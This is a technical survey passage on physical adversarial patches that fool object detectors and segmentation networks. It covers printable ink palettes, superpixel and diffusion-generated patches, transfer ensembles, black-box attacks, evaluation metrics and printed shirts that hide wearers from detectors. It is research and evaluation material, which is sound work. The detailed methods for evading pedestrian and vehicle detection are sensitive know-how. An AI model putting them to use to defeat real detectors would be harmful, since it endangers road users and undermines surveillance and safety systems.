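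$$L_{ink} = \frac{1}{\Delta_{ref}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\beta \log \sum_{k} e^{-\Delta E(p,\,c_k)/\beta}\right]$$

Here Δ*E* is the CIEDE2000 difference between a patch pixel *p* and an ink *c<sub>k</sub>*, and Δ<sub>ref</sub> is a constant that sets the scale. The formula approximates the distance to the nearest ink but lets inks that are nearly as close influence the gradient. With β set to 0.25, two inks at distances of 5.00 and 5.25 receive about 73% and 27% of the weight, while at distances of 5 and 6 the nearer ink receives 98%. Both inks can therefore influence the gradient of a pixel midway between them, which the nearest-colour formula of 2019 does not allow.

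### One patch design with two sets of inks

Shrestha and colleagues then computed two kinds of patch with the same values for all 17 recorded settings, including size, training images and number of steps. One kind used evenly spaced colours from the RGB cube, and the other the measured inks. They had full access to one segmentation network, SegFormer-B0, and one detector, RetinaNet, and tested the other networks by transfer.

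The images came from a simulated city. The experiments used 855 views of seven vehicles to compute the patches and 2,534 views of three other vehicles, a box truck and two pickups, to test them. The simulated camera flew at 19 to 63 metres and pointed down at angles from vertical to 70 degrees. An unoptimised decal of the same size served as a control. Its results are the same for both sets of inks, so it does not affect the differences below.

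Most of the segmentation networks choose from a fixed list of classes. CLIPSeg takes a written description of what to find, such as "a car", so it is called open-vocabulary. The table gives the mean attack success rate over three runs with different random seeds. The last column shows whether the ranges of the two sets of runs were separate.

| Network | Evenly spaced colours | Measured inks | Difference | Ranges separate |
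|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 0.655 | 0.775 | +0.120 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.106 | 0.147 | +0.041 | Yes |
| FCN-R50 | 0.187 | 0.213 | +0.025 | No |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 0.050 | 0.060 | +0.010 | No |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.012 | 0.017 | +0.005 | Yes |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.037 | 0.035 | −0.003 | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 0.553 | 0.434 | −0.120 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.536 | 0.414 | −0.122 | Yes |
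| RetinaNet (detector) | 0.054 | 0.051 | −0.002 | No |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0.034 | 0.027 | −0.007 | Barely |
| FCOS (detector) | 0.066 | 0.056 | −0.010 | Yes |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 0.062 | 0.044 | −0.018 | Yes |

The measured inks helped the attack on three of the six fixed-list segmentation networks and hurt it on CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. The other five comparisons are inconclusive because the differences were too small, including Faster R-CNN, where the ranges were only 0.0004 apart. A printer's limited gamut can evidently make a patch stronger or weaker, depending on the network.

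In the first run, the measured inks did better on all six fixed-list segmentation networks, but two more runs reversed one of those results and left two others unresolved. A small difference between two single patches can therefore be misleading, and many patch studies, including the one from 2019, report only one patch of each kind.

Three runs is still a small sample. If the inks made no difference, two sets of three runs would fail to overlap one time in ten, so about one of the twelve comparisons should show no overlap by chance. Seven clearly showed none, although the comparisons aren't independent, because all twelve test the same six patches.

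DeepLabv3 shows the largest gain, 0.120, but it found only 678 of the 2,534 vehicles (27%) when they had no decal, so the gain amounts to about 81 of those 678 views. For SegFormer-B2, the gain of 0.005 is about 11 views out of roughly 2,200. SegFormer-B0 offers the most useful evidence of a benefit, with a gain of about 74 views out of the 1,800 in which it had found the vehicle.

These results also come from simulated decals. The patch with evenly spaced colours contained many colours that the real printer could not make, with a median difference of 8.0 from the nearest printable colour. Printing would change those colours, probably weakening the attack, so the comparison may understate the practical value of using measured inks. A small trial with printed decals on model vehicles could not show whether it does, because the trial did not test both patches.

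### Saturation, number of inks and hue

Shrestha and colleagues had a plausible explanation for the gains. Printable colours are duller, and a restricted palette leaves the optimiser less room to create fine texture that the camera will lose anyway. To test this, they computed eleven more patches, one of them a repeat with the measured inks, and tested them on SegFormer-B0. They changed only the palette:

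- They kept eight inks with the same hue and lightness but scaled their chroma. Success was 0.103 at a mean chroma of 16.4, 0.151 at the measured level of 32.8, 0.146 at 47.7 and 0.142 at 58.6.
- They kept chroma close to the measured level but changed the number of inks. Success was 0.110 with three inks, 0.119 with five, 0.151 with eight, 0.107 with sixteen and 0.126 with thirty-two.
- They kept eight inks with the measured lightness and nearly the measured chroma but drew the hues at random. Three such palettes gave 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136.

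Repeated runs with a single palette had varied with a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the three palettes at or above the measured chroma are indistinguishable. However, the evenly spaced colours, with a mean chroma of 54.6, had reached only 0.106. Duller colours therefore don't explain the gain, and a very dull palette weakens the attack. The results also show no trend with the number of inks.

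The evidence against an effect of the number of inks is weaker than the evidence against chroma. To get a palette of five or sixteen colours, the program chose different colours from the chart, so the hues changed along with the number. If hue matters as much as the random palettes suggest, those changes in hue could hide a modest effect of the number of inks.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the particular colours matter more than their number or vividness. The random palettes' scores have a standard deviation of 0.053, about three times the variation between runs, but most of that spread comes from the single palette that scored 0.035. The other two are 0.023 apart, a difference that might appear from repeating the same run. The evidence that hue is the cause is promising but not conclusive, because it comes from one run per palette, three random palettes and one network. Shrestha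 and colleagues leave open why the measured colours should suit some networks and not others, and suggest testing many more random palettes with several runs each.

An attacker therefore can't infer much about the strength of an attack from a low printability score. Two palettes that are equally printable and equally vivid can still produce very different patches.

### The combined cost of looking real

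A decal in colours the printer can reproduce may still look odd on the roof of a lorry. Shrestha and colleagues therefore add constraints in stages. They first blur away detail the camera could not resolve, then add a smoothness loss, then the ink palette constraint. The final stage also keeps the patch close in colour to an ordinary cargo marking.

Ordinary TV would erase the outlines of that marking together with the noise. Their version multiplies the penalty at each point by an exponential factor that shrinks wherever the reference design has an edge:

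$$L_{flat} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert\nabla \delta(u)\rVert\; e^{-\lVert\nabla a(u)\rVert/\kappa}\right]$$

Here δ is the patch, *a* is the reference marking, *u* is a point on it and κ is 0.10. Where the marking changes by 0.2 between neighbouring pixels, the penalty is 14% of its usual value, so the optimiser can keep the outline while smoothing the area on either side.

For a decal 1.2 metres wide, the success rate on SegFormer-B0 fell from 0.042 with free pixels to 0.001 with all the constraints, or from about 76 vehicle views to about two. The patch was not very effective even with free pixels. The number of values the optimiser could adjust fell from 196,608 to 378.

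The comparison covers only the two ends of the scale, so it can't show whether the smoothing, the inks or the resemblance to a cargo marking weakened the attack. In shorter runs at every level, smoothing without a palette gave the best result. Shrestha and colleagues reasonably discount this result because 400 steps are too few to optimise nearly 200,000 free values.

Larger decals lost less. At 2 metres, a free-pixel patch succeeded in 0.265 of cases over the whole test set, against 0.127 for the printable patch from the first run with measured inks. The free-pixel patch also skipped the simulated effects of printing, so the constraints on appearance don't explain the whole gap. In a separate test on a fifth of the images, with 1,000 training steps instead of 3,000, the figures were much closer, at 0.171 and 0.147. A free-pixel patch seems to need longer training to benefit from its extra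 freedom, so a short experiment can make the printability constraint appear to have almost no effect on success.

The gain from measured inks is consistent with the loss from all the constraints, because the ink comparison only replaces one restricted palette with another. Both patches keep the smoothing and the reference design. The comparison shows that some printable palettes work better than an arbitrary set of vivid colours, but an attacker who could print any pixel pattern exactly would probably still do better.

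### Superpixels instead of pixel-level smoothing

TV discourages differences between neighbouring pixels but does not specify where the flat areas should be. Bagley and colleagues create flat areas directly by grouping the patch's pixels into superpixels, small regions of a single colour, and repeating the grouping throughout the optimisation. Larger areas of one colour should change less when a camera or a resizing program mixes neighbouring pixels.

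They form the groups with an algorithm called simple linear iterative clustering (SLIC). It describes each pixel by five numbers, two for its position and three for its colour, and gives each cluster a centre of the same kind. The distance from pixel *x<sub>i</sub>* to centre *μ<sub>j</sub>* combines the difference in position, *D<sub>s</sub>*, and the difference in colour, *D<sub>c</sub>*:

$$D(x_i, \mu_j) = \sqrt{\omega D_s^2 + D_c^2}$$

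The algorithm assigns pixels to nearby centres and moves each centre to the average of its pixels. A larger ω produces more compact regions. The program then paints every pixel in a cluster with the cluster's average colour.

The optimiser needs to know how a change to one original pixel affects the painted patch, and the assignments make this awkward, because a pixel either belongs to a cluster or does not. Bagley and colleagues assume that a very small change in colour leaves all the assignments as they are. At the best positions for the centres, the derivative of the total distance with respect to each centre is zero. The implicit function theorem then gives the rate at which the centres must move to keep it at zero when a pixel changes. For the colours, the result is

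$$\frac{\partial \hat{C}}{\partial C} = A\,\Gamma A^{\top}$$

where *C* holds the original colours and *Ĉ* the painted ones. The matrix *A* records which pixel belongs to which cluster, and Γ holds one divided by the number of pixels in each cluster.

In a cluster of 25 pixels, raising the red value of one pixel by 0.5 raises the cluster's average by 0.02, and all 25 painted pixels change by that amount. In the backward pass, every original pixel receives the average of the loss gradients over its cluster. Differentiating the average with the cluster assignments held fixed gives the same result. The cluster borders receive no gradient and move only when the program regroups the updated pixels.

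Bagley and colleagues tried 500 to 4,000 clusters, three values of ω, and training with and without TV. The attack was weak below about 1,000 clusters, improved sharply around that number and then levelled off. The value of ω made little difference. Removing TV had a negligible effect on average objectness in the pasted test, but this is weak evidence about ordinary patches, because superpixels already give the patch large flat areas and TV had less to smooth. They did not repeat the test on a patch without superpixels.

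Bagley and colleagues chose two superpixel patches for further tests. Against YOLOv2, these lowered average precision to 22.23% and 16.28%, compared with 24.97% for the ordinary 2019 patch. Clustering a patch after it was finished gave 30.64%, so the clusters have to be in place while the patch is optimized. The superpixel patches had no NPS term, and their advantage is much larger over the 2019 version that also lacked it, which gave 44.60%. Both comparisons are between patches from a large search and single alternatives. If the team picked the best patches after seeing their scores, part of the advantage comes from that selection.

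Transfer improved only slightly on most networks. On Faster R-CNN, average precision was 72.55% with the 2019 patch and 68.86% and 71.11% with the two superpixel patches. On YOLOv5s, the small version of a later YOLO detector, the 2019 patch was more effective, reducing average precision to 33.25%, compared with 37.73% and 44.20% for the superpixel patches.

For the physical comparison, they put a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities so they could swap patches without moving anything else. This controls position, pose and light unusually well, but does not test printed colours. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side, with a black screen and random noise as controls. The superpixel patches lowered the detector's scores more than the 2019 patch did at most distances and angles, though the results varied erratically, and all the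 patches tended to weaken with distance.

In tests with real people, both kinds of patch failed in most cases when the person shifted or rotated the patch. Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests of the patches on detectors they had not used in training, but wrote that the transfer results were not good enough to report.

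## Tests with patches pasted into photographs

Most published results on patches come from pasted tests, mainly because they are much quicker than printing and filming. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared 14 patches and a noise control on eight detectors, using about 24,300 existing photographs. Their filmed test covered four patches and one pedestrian. Software can also paste a control square in the same place as the patch, so pasted tests are good at isolating the effect of the pattern, but not at predicting how well it will work when printed on cloth and filmed.

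### Why a patch fails on another detector

The optimiser uses the gradients of one network, so the patch may end up with details that affect only that network. *MVPatch* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a form of overfitting. A patch fitted to one detector does badly on others, just as a network that has memorised its training photographs does badly on new ones. The usual remedy is to add more variety during the optimisation.

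An ensemble gets this variety by running several detectors at each step and combining their scores. Zhou and colleagues describe combining them by taking either the average or the maximum. If two detectors give scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the optimiser works on both detectors, whereas the maximum is 0.8 and it works only on the second.

In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) get variety from a single detector, a method they call self-ensembling. While training a patch, they vary the photographs, randomly change the strength of some of the detector's internal layers, and blank out a random part of the patch. The blanking, called patch cutout, stops the optimiser from relying on one small region. They trained a patch against each of eight detectors and tested it on the other seven. Their patches did much better than those from the 2019 method, both on the detectors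 they were trained against and on unseen ones.

Cao and colleagues found the same ranking with patches computed on YOLOv2. The T-SEA patch lowered mAP to 20.7% on YOLOv2 and 53.4% on Faster R-CNN, while noise left it at about 82% on both, so the patch lost about half of its effect on the unseen detector. The 2019 patch lowered mAP by only 5 points more than noise did on YOLOv2 and 8 points more on Faster R-CNN, a far smaller difference than in its original test. Most of these photographs were street scenes with small pedestrians, which probably explains some of the discrepancy.

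Transfer also depends on how fragile the other detector is. When Cao and colleagues computed their own patch on YOLOv4, it lowered that detector's mAP to 62.6% but YOLOv2's to 28.0%. Testing transfer only on old or small detectors may therefore make a patch look more general than it is.

### AdvAD and the weighting of several detectors

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, present an ensemble method called AdvAD. They computed a patch on the INRIA photographs against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. The program flips, rotates, recolours and crops the photographs, pastes the patch at the centre of each detected object, and minimises a weighted sum of the detectors' losses:

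$$L = \sum_{m} \alpha_m L_m, \qquad \alpha_m \leftarrow \alpha_m - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_m}$$

Here *L<sub>m</sub>* is the loss on detector *m*, α<sub>m</sub> is its weight and η is a small step size. The derivative of the sum with respect to α<sub>m</sub> is *L<sub>m</sub>*, so the detector with the higher loss loses weight faster. If both weights start at 0.5, the losses are 0.8 and 0.2, and η is 0.1, the weights fall to 0.42 and 0.48. Rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.47 and 0.53, so the program now gives slightly more weight to the detector it is already fooling.

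Zhu and colleagues weight the detectors' losses to stop a detector with a large loss from dominating. Taking the maximum does the opposite, and it isn't obvious which should transfer better. The weighting made little difference in their ablation, where removing it raised mAP by at most 0.4 points on any of three detectors.

The table gives mAP over all classes on MS COCO, where lower values mean a stronger attack.

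| Patch | Computed against | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 60.10% | 52.53% | 56.19% |
| White square | None | 53.75% | 45.61% | 52.07% |
| 2019 method | YOLOv5 | 25.24% | 33.57% | 37.47% |
| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 28.22% | 34.41% | 40.06% |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN | 23.61% | 29.27% | 32.08% |

SSD, another single-pass detector, is the only one of the three that was not used to make any of the patches, so only its results fairly test transfer. AdvAD beat the 2019 method on SSD by 5.4 points, and by 2.5 points on Pascal VOC. Some of this advantage may come from AdvAD using two detectors instead of one.

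T-SEA did worse than the 2019 method in this comparison, whereas Huang's and Cao's groups found the reverse. The studies used different photographs and patch sizes, and probably ran the older methods with different settings, so a ranking from one benchmark of pasted patches may not hold on another.

The ablation gives little support to Zhu and colleagues' claim that every component helps transfer. On SSD, the unseen detector, removing patch cutout weakened the attack, raising mAP by one point to 33.10%. Removing either the classification loss or total variation made the attack slightly stronger, lowering mAP to 30.29% and 31.87% respectively. Total variation did help on Faster R-CNN, where removing it raised mAP to 37.81%.

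Even these differences may be partly due to chance. A patch computed against Faster R-CNN and SSD lowered YOLOv5's mAP to 28.15%, while one computed against YOLOv5 and SSD lowered it only to 33.09%. It would be odd if access to a detector made the attack on it weaker. Either some pairs of detectors are hard to optimise against together, or single runs vary by several points. Zhu and colleagues published only one figure for each combination, so the variation between runs is unknown.

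To test the patches physically, they photographed printouts of patched images, then put printed patches on people and vehicles indoors and outdoors. They published example pictures in which detections disappear and wrote that success rates were high, but didn't give the rates or the number of frames.

### Attacks that use only the detector's scores

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, designed PatchBandit for an attacker who can read a detector's scores but not its weights. It computes a new patch for each photograph and chooses the location, pattern and size together:

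- It divides the image into a grid and scores each location by its overlap with the object, its texture and whether it touches the border. It learns from each trial which of these features matter, while still trying uncertain locations now and then.
- It makes random variations of the patch, submits each one, and moves the pixels towards the variations that lowered the original object's score. This estimates a gradient without access to the network.
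- It enlarges the patch only after several rounds without progress.

A PatchBandit attack counts as successful if the highest score for the original class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less on the plain image. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for the transformer-based YOLOS. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, but only 0.9% for Faster R-CNN.

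The number of queries PatchBandit needs is less clear. One table gives a median of 1,079 for YOLOv5, and another gives 49 for the same success rate and patch area. MohajerAnsari and colleagues use the lower figure to claim over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier attack that needed 110,000. With the higher figure, the ratio is about a hundred. The earlier attack produced one universal patch, whereas PatchBandit has to start again for each photograph.

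The reported confidence drop of 0.075 on Faster R-CNN is hard to reconcile with a success rule that requires a drop of 0.25. There is also no result for an unoptimised square, which could reduce detection just by covering the object, since the program may place the patch directly over it. Choosing locations by their features made little difference to the success rate. Without those features, the attack still succeeded 78.9% of the time on YOLOv5, although it needed about twice as many queries on Faster R-CNN.

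MohajerAnsari and colleagues also printed a patch for a bottle and reported results from four photographs. YOLOv5 labelled the original bottle "chair" from the front and "tvmonitor" at a slight tilt. It still labelled two other bottles "bottle", with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but placed the boxes badly. Both results would count as failures under the digital test's rule.

The idea that a patch need not cover its target dates back to at least 2018. *DPatch* (2018) reports that patches made for classifiers failed on Faster R-CNN, which classifies about 20,000 regions per image, far too many for such a patch to affect. Its own patch, 40 pixels square, attacks the box positions and the classes at the same time. One version makes the detector report only the patch. According to *Suppress with a Patch* (2022), DPatch's code always put the patch in the top left corner, away from the objects.

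A patch can affect the detection of an object it doesn't cover because a box's score depends partly on pixels outside the box. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter used the detector's ordinary training loss with the correct boxes and labels, but changed the patch to raise the loss. The attack looked more practical than earlier ones because an attacker would not have to touch the target.

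### Patches that look like dogs or flowers

A guard may notice a square of bright, meaningless colour even if the detector misses the person holding it. In 2021, Hu, Kung and colleagues tried to make patches less conspicuous by searching for them among the images that a trained generator can produce. The generator, part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into a realistic picture of something like a dog.

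*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes how to search a generator's output for a picture of a dog that lowers the detector's person score. The program feeds a latent vector to the generator, pastes the resulting picture into a photograph and runs the detector. It then follows the gradient back through the detector and the generator, changes the latent vector slightly and repeats. The generator's weights stay fixed, so each change produces a different picture of a dog. A related method, TnT, uses a generator trained on flowers, but it attacks classifiers.

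The generator partly replaces the smoothness loss, because its pictures tend to be as smooth as the photographs it was trained on, whereas freely optimised pixels can turn into noise. However, fur and petals have fine detail, and an unusual latent vector can still give a noisy picture. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023), which searches a GAN's latent space using only the detector's scores, still includes total variation in its loss. The generator does not replace the printability loss, because a natural-looking flower can have colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

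Zhou and colleagues optimise the patch's pixels directly, which takes less computing than using a generator. They penalise the patch's distance from a chosen picture, such as a painting, and keep both the smoothness and printability losses.

Diffusion models produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps, often guided by a written prompt. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) uses one in place of the GAN and reports patches that look more natural and have competitive attack strength. In *Diff-NAT* (AAAI 2026), Yan, Zou and colleagues search over both the prompt and the starting noise.

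The method starts with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog". The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the program alternates between changing the numbers for "dog" and changing the starting noise, so the picture can drift from a dog towards a bird or something less definite. The loss is the highest product of objectness and person score, with no separate term for smoothness or printability. On YOLOv3, average precision was 56.53% when only the noise was changed, 32.97% when only the prompt was changed, and 22.87% when both were changed.

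#### How viewers rate the patches

Yan, Zou and colleagues showed 45 people 16 patches, six from Diff-NAT and ten from other methods, and asked each person to pick the four most natural. If everyone had picked at random, about 25% of people would have chosen each patch. The best Diff-NAT patch was chosen by 75.56%. The next eight were each chosen by between 27% and 38%, most of them only slightly above chance.

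The vote ranks patches against one another. The set contained no ordinary pictures, so even the winner might look odd beside a real photograph of a dog. The vote also doesn't test whether a guard would notice a person wearing a large square picture on their chest, however natural it looks.

#### The cost in attack strength

Requiring a patch to look natural restricts the search for an effective pattern, so it should weaken the attack, but how much depends on the comparison. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Hu's patch was stronger than the unconstrained 2019 patch on all eight detectors. On YOLOv2, for example, mAP was 72.9% with Hu's patch and 76.3% with the 2019 patch, where a lower score means a stronger attack. Hu's patch was far weaker than the T-SEA patch, which reached 20.7%. Zhu and colleagues found a naturalistic patch weaker than the 2019 method, with an average mAP on MS COCO of 42.7%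 against 32.1%, but they computed the two averages on different detectors.

Yan and colleagues did not include an unconstrained patch in their tables, so their results can't settle this. The results do suggest that a patch's strength depends heavily on the subject of its picture. With the prompt fixed and only the noise adjusted, average precision on YOLOv3 was 24.24% for a dog, 25.35% for an astronaut on a horse, 53.88% for a cat on a windowsill and 60.11% for a field of sunflowers. An attacker who needs a particular picture may therefore have to accept a much weaker patch.

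Diff-NAT beat the rival naturalistic methods on all six detectors when each patch was tested against the detector used to compute it. Its advantage was less consistent on unseen detectors, where a rival did better in 11 of the 30 combinations of training detector and unseen detector. The physical test, with printed patches 40 cm square, consists of example pictures.

### One set of detections, several success rates

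Cao and colleagues argue that average precision and the attack success rate both exaggerate how well attacks work, because a person counts as missed when the only box around them falls short of the IoU threshold, even though a car's software could still brake for that person. Average precision also falls when a patch splits one good box into several bad ones.

The proposed practical attack success rate counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them at all. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.

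Suppose a detector finds all four people in two photographs, and then all four wear patches. In the first photograph, Ana still gets a good box, Ben gets a box around his head, and Carl gets none. In the second, Dina gets two small boxes on different parts of her body. The detector's output is the same whichever measure we use:

- The ordinary attack success rate is 75%, because only Ana has a matching box.
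- The share of people with no box at all is 25%, because only Carl has disappeared.
- The practical rate is 50%, because one of the two photographs contains a hidden person.
- Average precision is 25% if Ana's box is the most confident of the four, but about 6% if it is the least confident.

The practical rate applies a stricter standard to each person, but counts a photograph as a success if at least one person in it disappears. If each of ten people in a photograph had an independent 10% chance of disappearing, the photograph would count as a success 65% of the time. The practical rate can therefore be higher than the ordinary one. Even noise patches scored between 16% and 23% on the eight detectors, so the noise score has to accompany any practical rate.

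The measures can also change which patch looks best. These are Cao and colleagues' results on Faster R-CNN for patches computed on YOLOv2:

| Patch | mAP | Ordinary success rate | Practical success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.50% | 17.04% | 23.07% |
| 2019 patch | 74.70% | 24.37% | 31.56% |
| Hu's naturalistic patch | 65.01% | 34.42% | 43.06% |
| Adversarial T-shirt pattern | 62.86% | 36.50% | 44.91% |
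| T-SEA | 53.39% | 32.41% | 26.03% |
| P3A (Cao and colleagues) | 27.00% | 52.55% | 47.46% |

T-SEA has the second-best mAP but hides someone in only 3% more images than noise does. This is good evidence that a large fall in mAP can come mostly from damaged boxes. Similarly, P3A, Cao and colleagues' own attack, leads the T-shirt pattern by 36 points in mAP but by less than 3 points in the practical rate.

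#### Small pedestrians in large images

P3A was designed for this measure. For each of the ten most confident boxes, the program multiplies the objectness, the person score and the IoU with the largest person in the image, then lowers the highest product. The product is small if a box is in the wrong place or has a low score. Lowering IoU alone failed even on a single image, because the detector still reported the person with high confidence.

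P3A also addresses a mismatch between the training photographs and images from a car's camera. The INRIA images are about 600 pixels across, while those in the driving datasets are at least 1,200 pixels wide. Pedestrians also take up much less of the frame in the driving images. Cao and colleagues add a border to half of the training images, making them 1,920 pixels square, because enlarging the photographs themselves would enlarge the people too. With the border, a person 300 pixels tall fills 16% of the image's height instead of about half.

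On seven driving datasets, the practical rate was 54.7% for P3A and 46.1% for T-SEA, averaged over patches computed on eight detectors. The main ablation varies only the loss, so it doesn't show how much of P3A's gain comes from the border. The attacks generally did worse on KITTI, whose images are about 1,230 by 370 pixels, than on datasets with larger images, so resolution is not the only difficulty.

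In the filmed test, a car approached a standing pedestrian at about 7 km/h. The longest run of frames in which YOLOv4-tiny missed the pedestrian was 69 (2.3 seconds) with the P3A patch, 12 with the 2019 patch, 9 with T-SEA and 5 with Hu's patch. It detected the same person reliably when they held blank paper. The 2019 patch outperformed T-SEA here, unlike in most of the pasted results, but the three-frame difference is too small to mean much.

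### One patch from many viewpoints

In a pasted test, each photograph usually gets a fresh, nearly front-facing copy of the patch. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, ask how well such tests predict the effect of a single print that stays on an object while the camera moves. They photograph a real scene from many positions and reconstruct it as a cloud of small, translucent coloured blobs, which software can render from new viewpoints. They then add the patch to an object's surface in the reconstruction, so it shrinks and slants with the object.

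To check the method, they printed patches for seven flat or nearly flat objects, including road signs, a book and a laptop, and took about 300 photographs of each. The patches were meant to make a classifier give a chosen label. They compared the prints with the reconstruction and with a flat overlay, which warps the patch to match the viewpoint and pastes it onto a clean rendering.

| Distance and angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | Reconstruction |
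|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m, 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m, 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| All photographs | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The overlay's overall success rate is only 6 points too high because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. From close up and to one side, it predicted a 60% success rate, but the print almost never worked. The reconstruction was much more accurate from that position, though it overestimated success at 3 metres and beyond.

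Yuan and Zhang attribute the overlay's error to the steep angle, but that can't be the whole explanation. At 1 to 3 metres, the prints worked slightly better at steep angles than from the front (66.89% against 60.71%). The check used only seven objects, so one or two that were unusually easy or hard to attack could have greatly changed a single row. It also used a classifier, so the size of the error for detectors is uncertain.

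They then tested detectors in reconstructions of 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, rendering 2,457 views of each. For each scene they computed a patch from one view, kept it fixed, and subtracted the failure rate without the patch from the rate with it. The attack generally weakened as the camera moved away from the original view. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, failed in different ranges of views even in the same scene. A patch optimised over hundreds of photographs, like the 2019 one, might weaken less than these patches, each fitted to a single view.

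In further tests with a classifier, expectation over transformation made the largest difference. Patches computed without it worked almost only near the original view. Simulating rotation, scale and perspective produced most of the benefit, while simulating only blur or a poor camera produced almost none. Changing the weight on total variation had a small effect, and changing the weight on the non-printability score had almost none. The result for the non-printability score is weak evidence about printed patches, because the reconstruction copies the patch's colours from the image file.

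## Filmed trials with printed patches and clothing

A patch on clothing has to work while the wearer moves. Unlike cardboard, a T-shirt folds, stretches and curves around the body, and an arm may cover part of it. The 2019 patch rarely worked when printed on a shirt. In much of the later work on clothing, researchers try to simulate how the cloth will distort a pattern before printing it.

### Wrinkles on a moving T-shirt

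To learn how a shirt deforms, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on one and filmed people moving in it. Software located up to 128 corners of the squares in each frame. Matching the corners between two frames showed how those points on the cloth had moved, and a thin-plate spline then estimated the movement of every pixel between them:

$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,U\left(\lVert \hat{p}_i - p \rVert\right), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

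Here *p* is a pixel at position (φ, ψ), Δ is how far it moves in one direction, and the *p̂<sub>i</sub>* are the checkerboard corners. The *a* terms shift, stretch or slant the whole sheet, and the *c* terms bend it locally. The program solves linear equations for the *a* and *c* terms, once for horizontal movement and once for vertical. The result resembles a thin metal sheet bent to pass through fixed points. If a fold pulls one corner 12 pixels left while the corners around it stay still, the pixels in between shift by smaller amounts.

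They filmed 40 short videos, used 30 to compute the pattern and kept the other 10 for digital tests. At each step, the program warped the pattern to match the cloth's movement and pasted it over the checkerboard. They replaced the non-printability score with a formula that predicts how each colour will look on a printed shirt. They fitted this formula to 960 colour samples photographed with an iPhone.

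The filmed test used 24 videos (928 frames) of two or three people walking, one of whom wore the adversarial shirt. The table gives the attack success rate in the digital and filmed tests.

| Shirt pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New method without wrinkles | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
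| New method with wrinkles | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Simulating wrinkles raised the success rate a lot in both the digital and printed tests, but with or without it, the new patterns lost about a quarter of their success when printed. The digital test already includes cloth movement, so this loss probably comes mostly from something else, such as the printing or the camera.

Both detectors found people in normal clothing more than 97% of the time, so few of the misses would have happened without the adversarial shirt. The shirt from the 2019 method is a rough control for bold prints. It seldom hid the wearer, so a bold print alone can't explain most of the 57%.

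The shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees from the front and 4 metres from the camera. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not resolve the pattern clearly. The success rate was 63% when the wearer ran in place and 32% when the wearer sat, which hides part of the shirt. In digital tests, patterns computed against one detector succeeded against the other only 10% to 13% of the time.

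Xu and colleagues also tested the smoothness loss on printed shirts. With a low weight on total variation, the success rate against YOLOv2 was 82% in the digital test and 51% on film. With three times the weight, which made the pattern smoother, the digital rate fell to 74% and the filmed rate rose to 57%, although a six-point difference between two shirts is modest.

### Posters, shirts and paper dolls

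Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) tested flat posters before clothes in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. They took 630 photographs at 15 places, using ten posters at two distances and two heights, along with photographs of people holding nothing. One poster was plain white, and another was their strongest patch held upside down. The upside-down poster did poorly, although its colours and shapes were the same. This is a stricter control than the square of random noise in the other 2019 study, and it suggests that the detector was responding to the particular pattern.

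For the clothing test, Wu and colleagues photographed one person in eight different shirts at ten places, from the front and back at two distances. With control photographs in ordinary clothes, this made 360 pictures, or 40 per shirt. The best shirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not transfer well. They counted a full success only if the detector drew no box on the person, which is stricter than the usual rule. Average precision fell further than the success rate suggests, because the detector often drew several fragmentary boxes on the person.

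Wu's group also tried thin-plate-spline warps, but these made its shirts and posters less effective, and the group thinks they made the optimisation too difficult. The two studies may not conflict, because Xu's group took its warps from film of a real shirt and tested on walking people, while Wu's group applied random warps and photographed a person in a few set views. Simulating wrinkles may help only when the simulation resembles the movement in the test.

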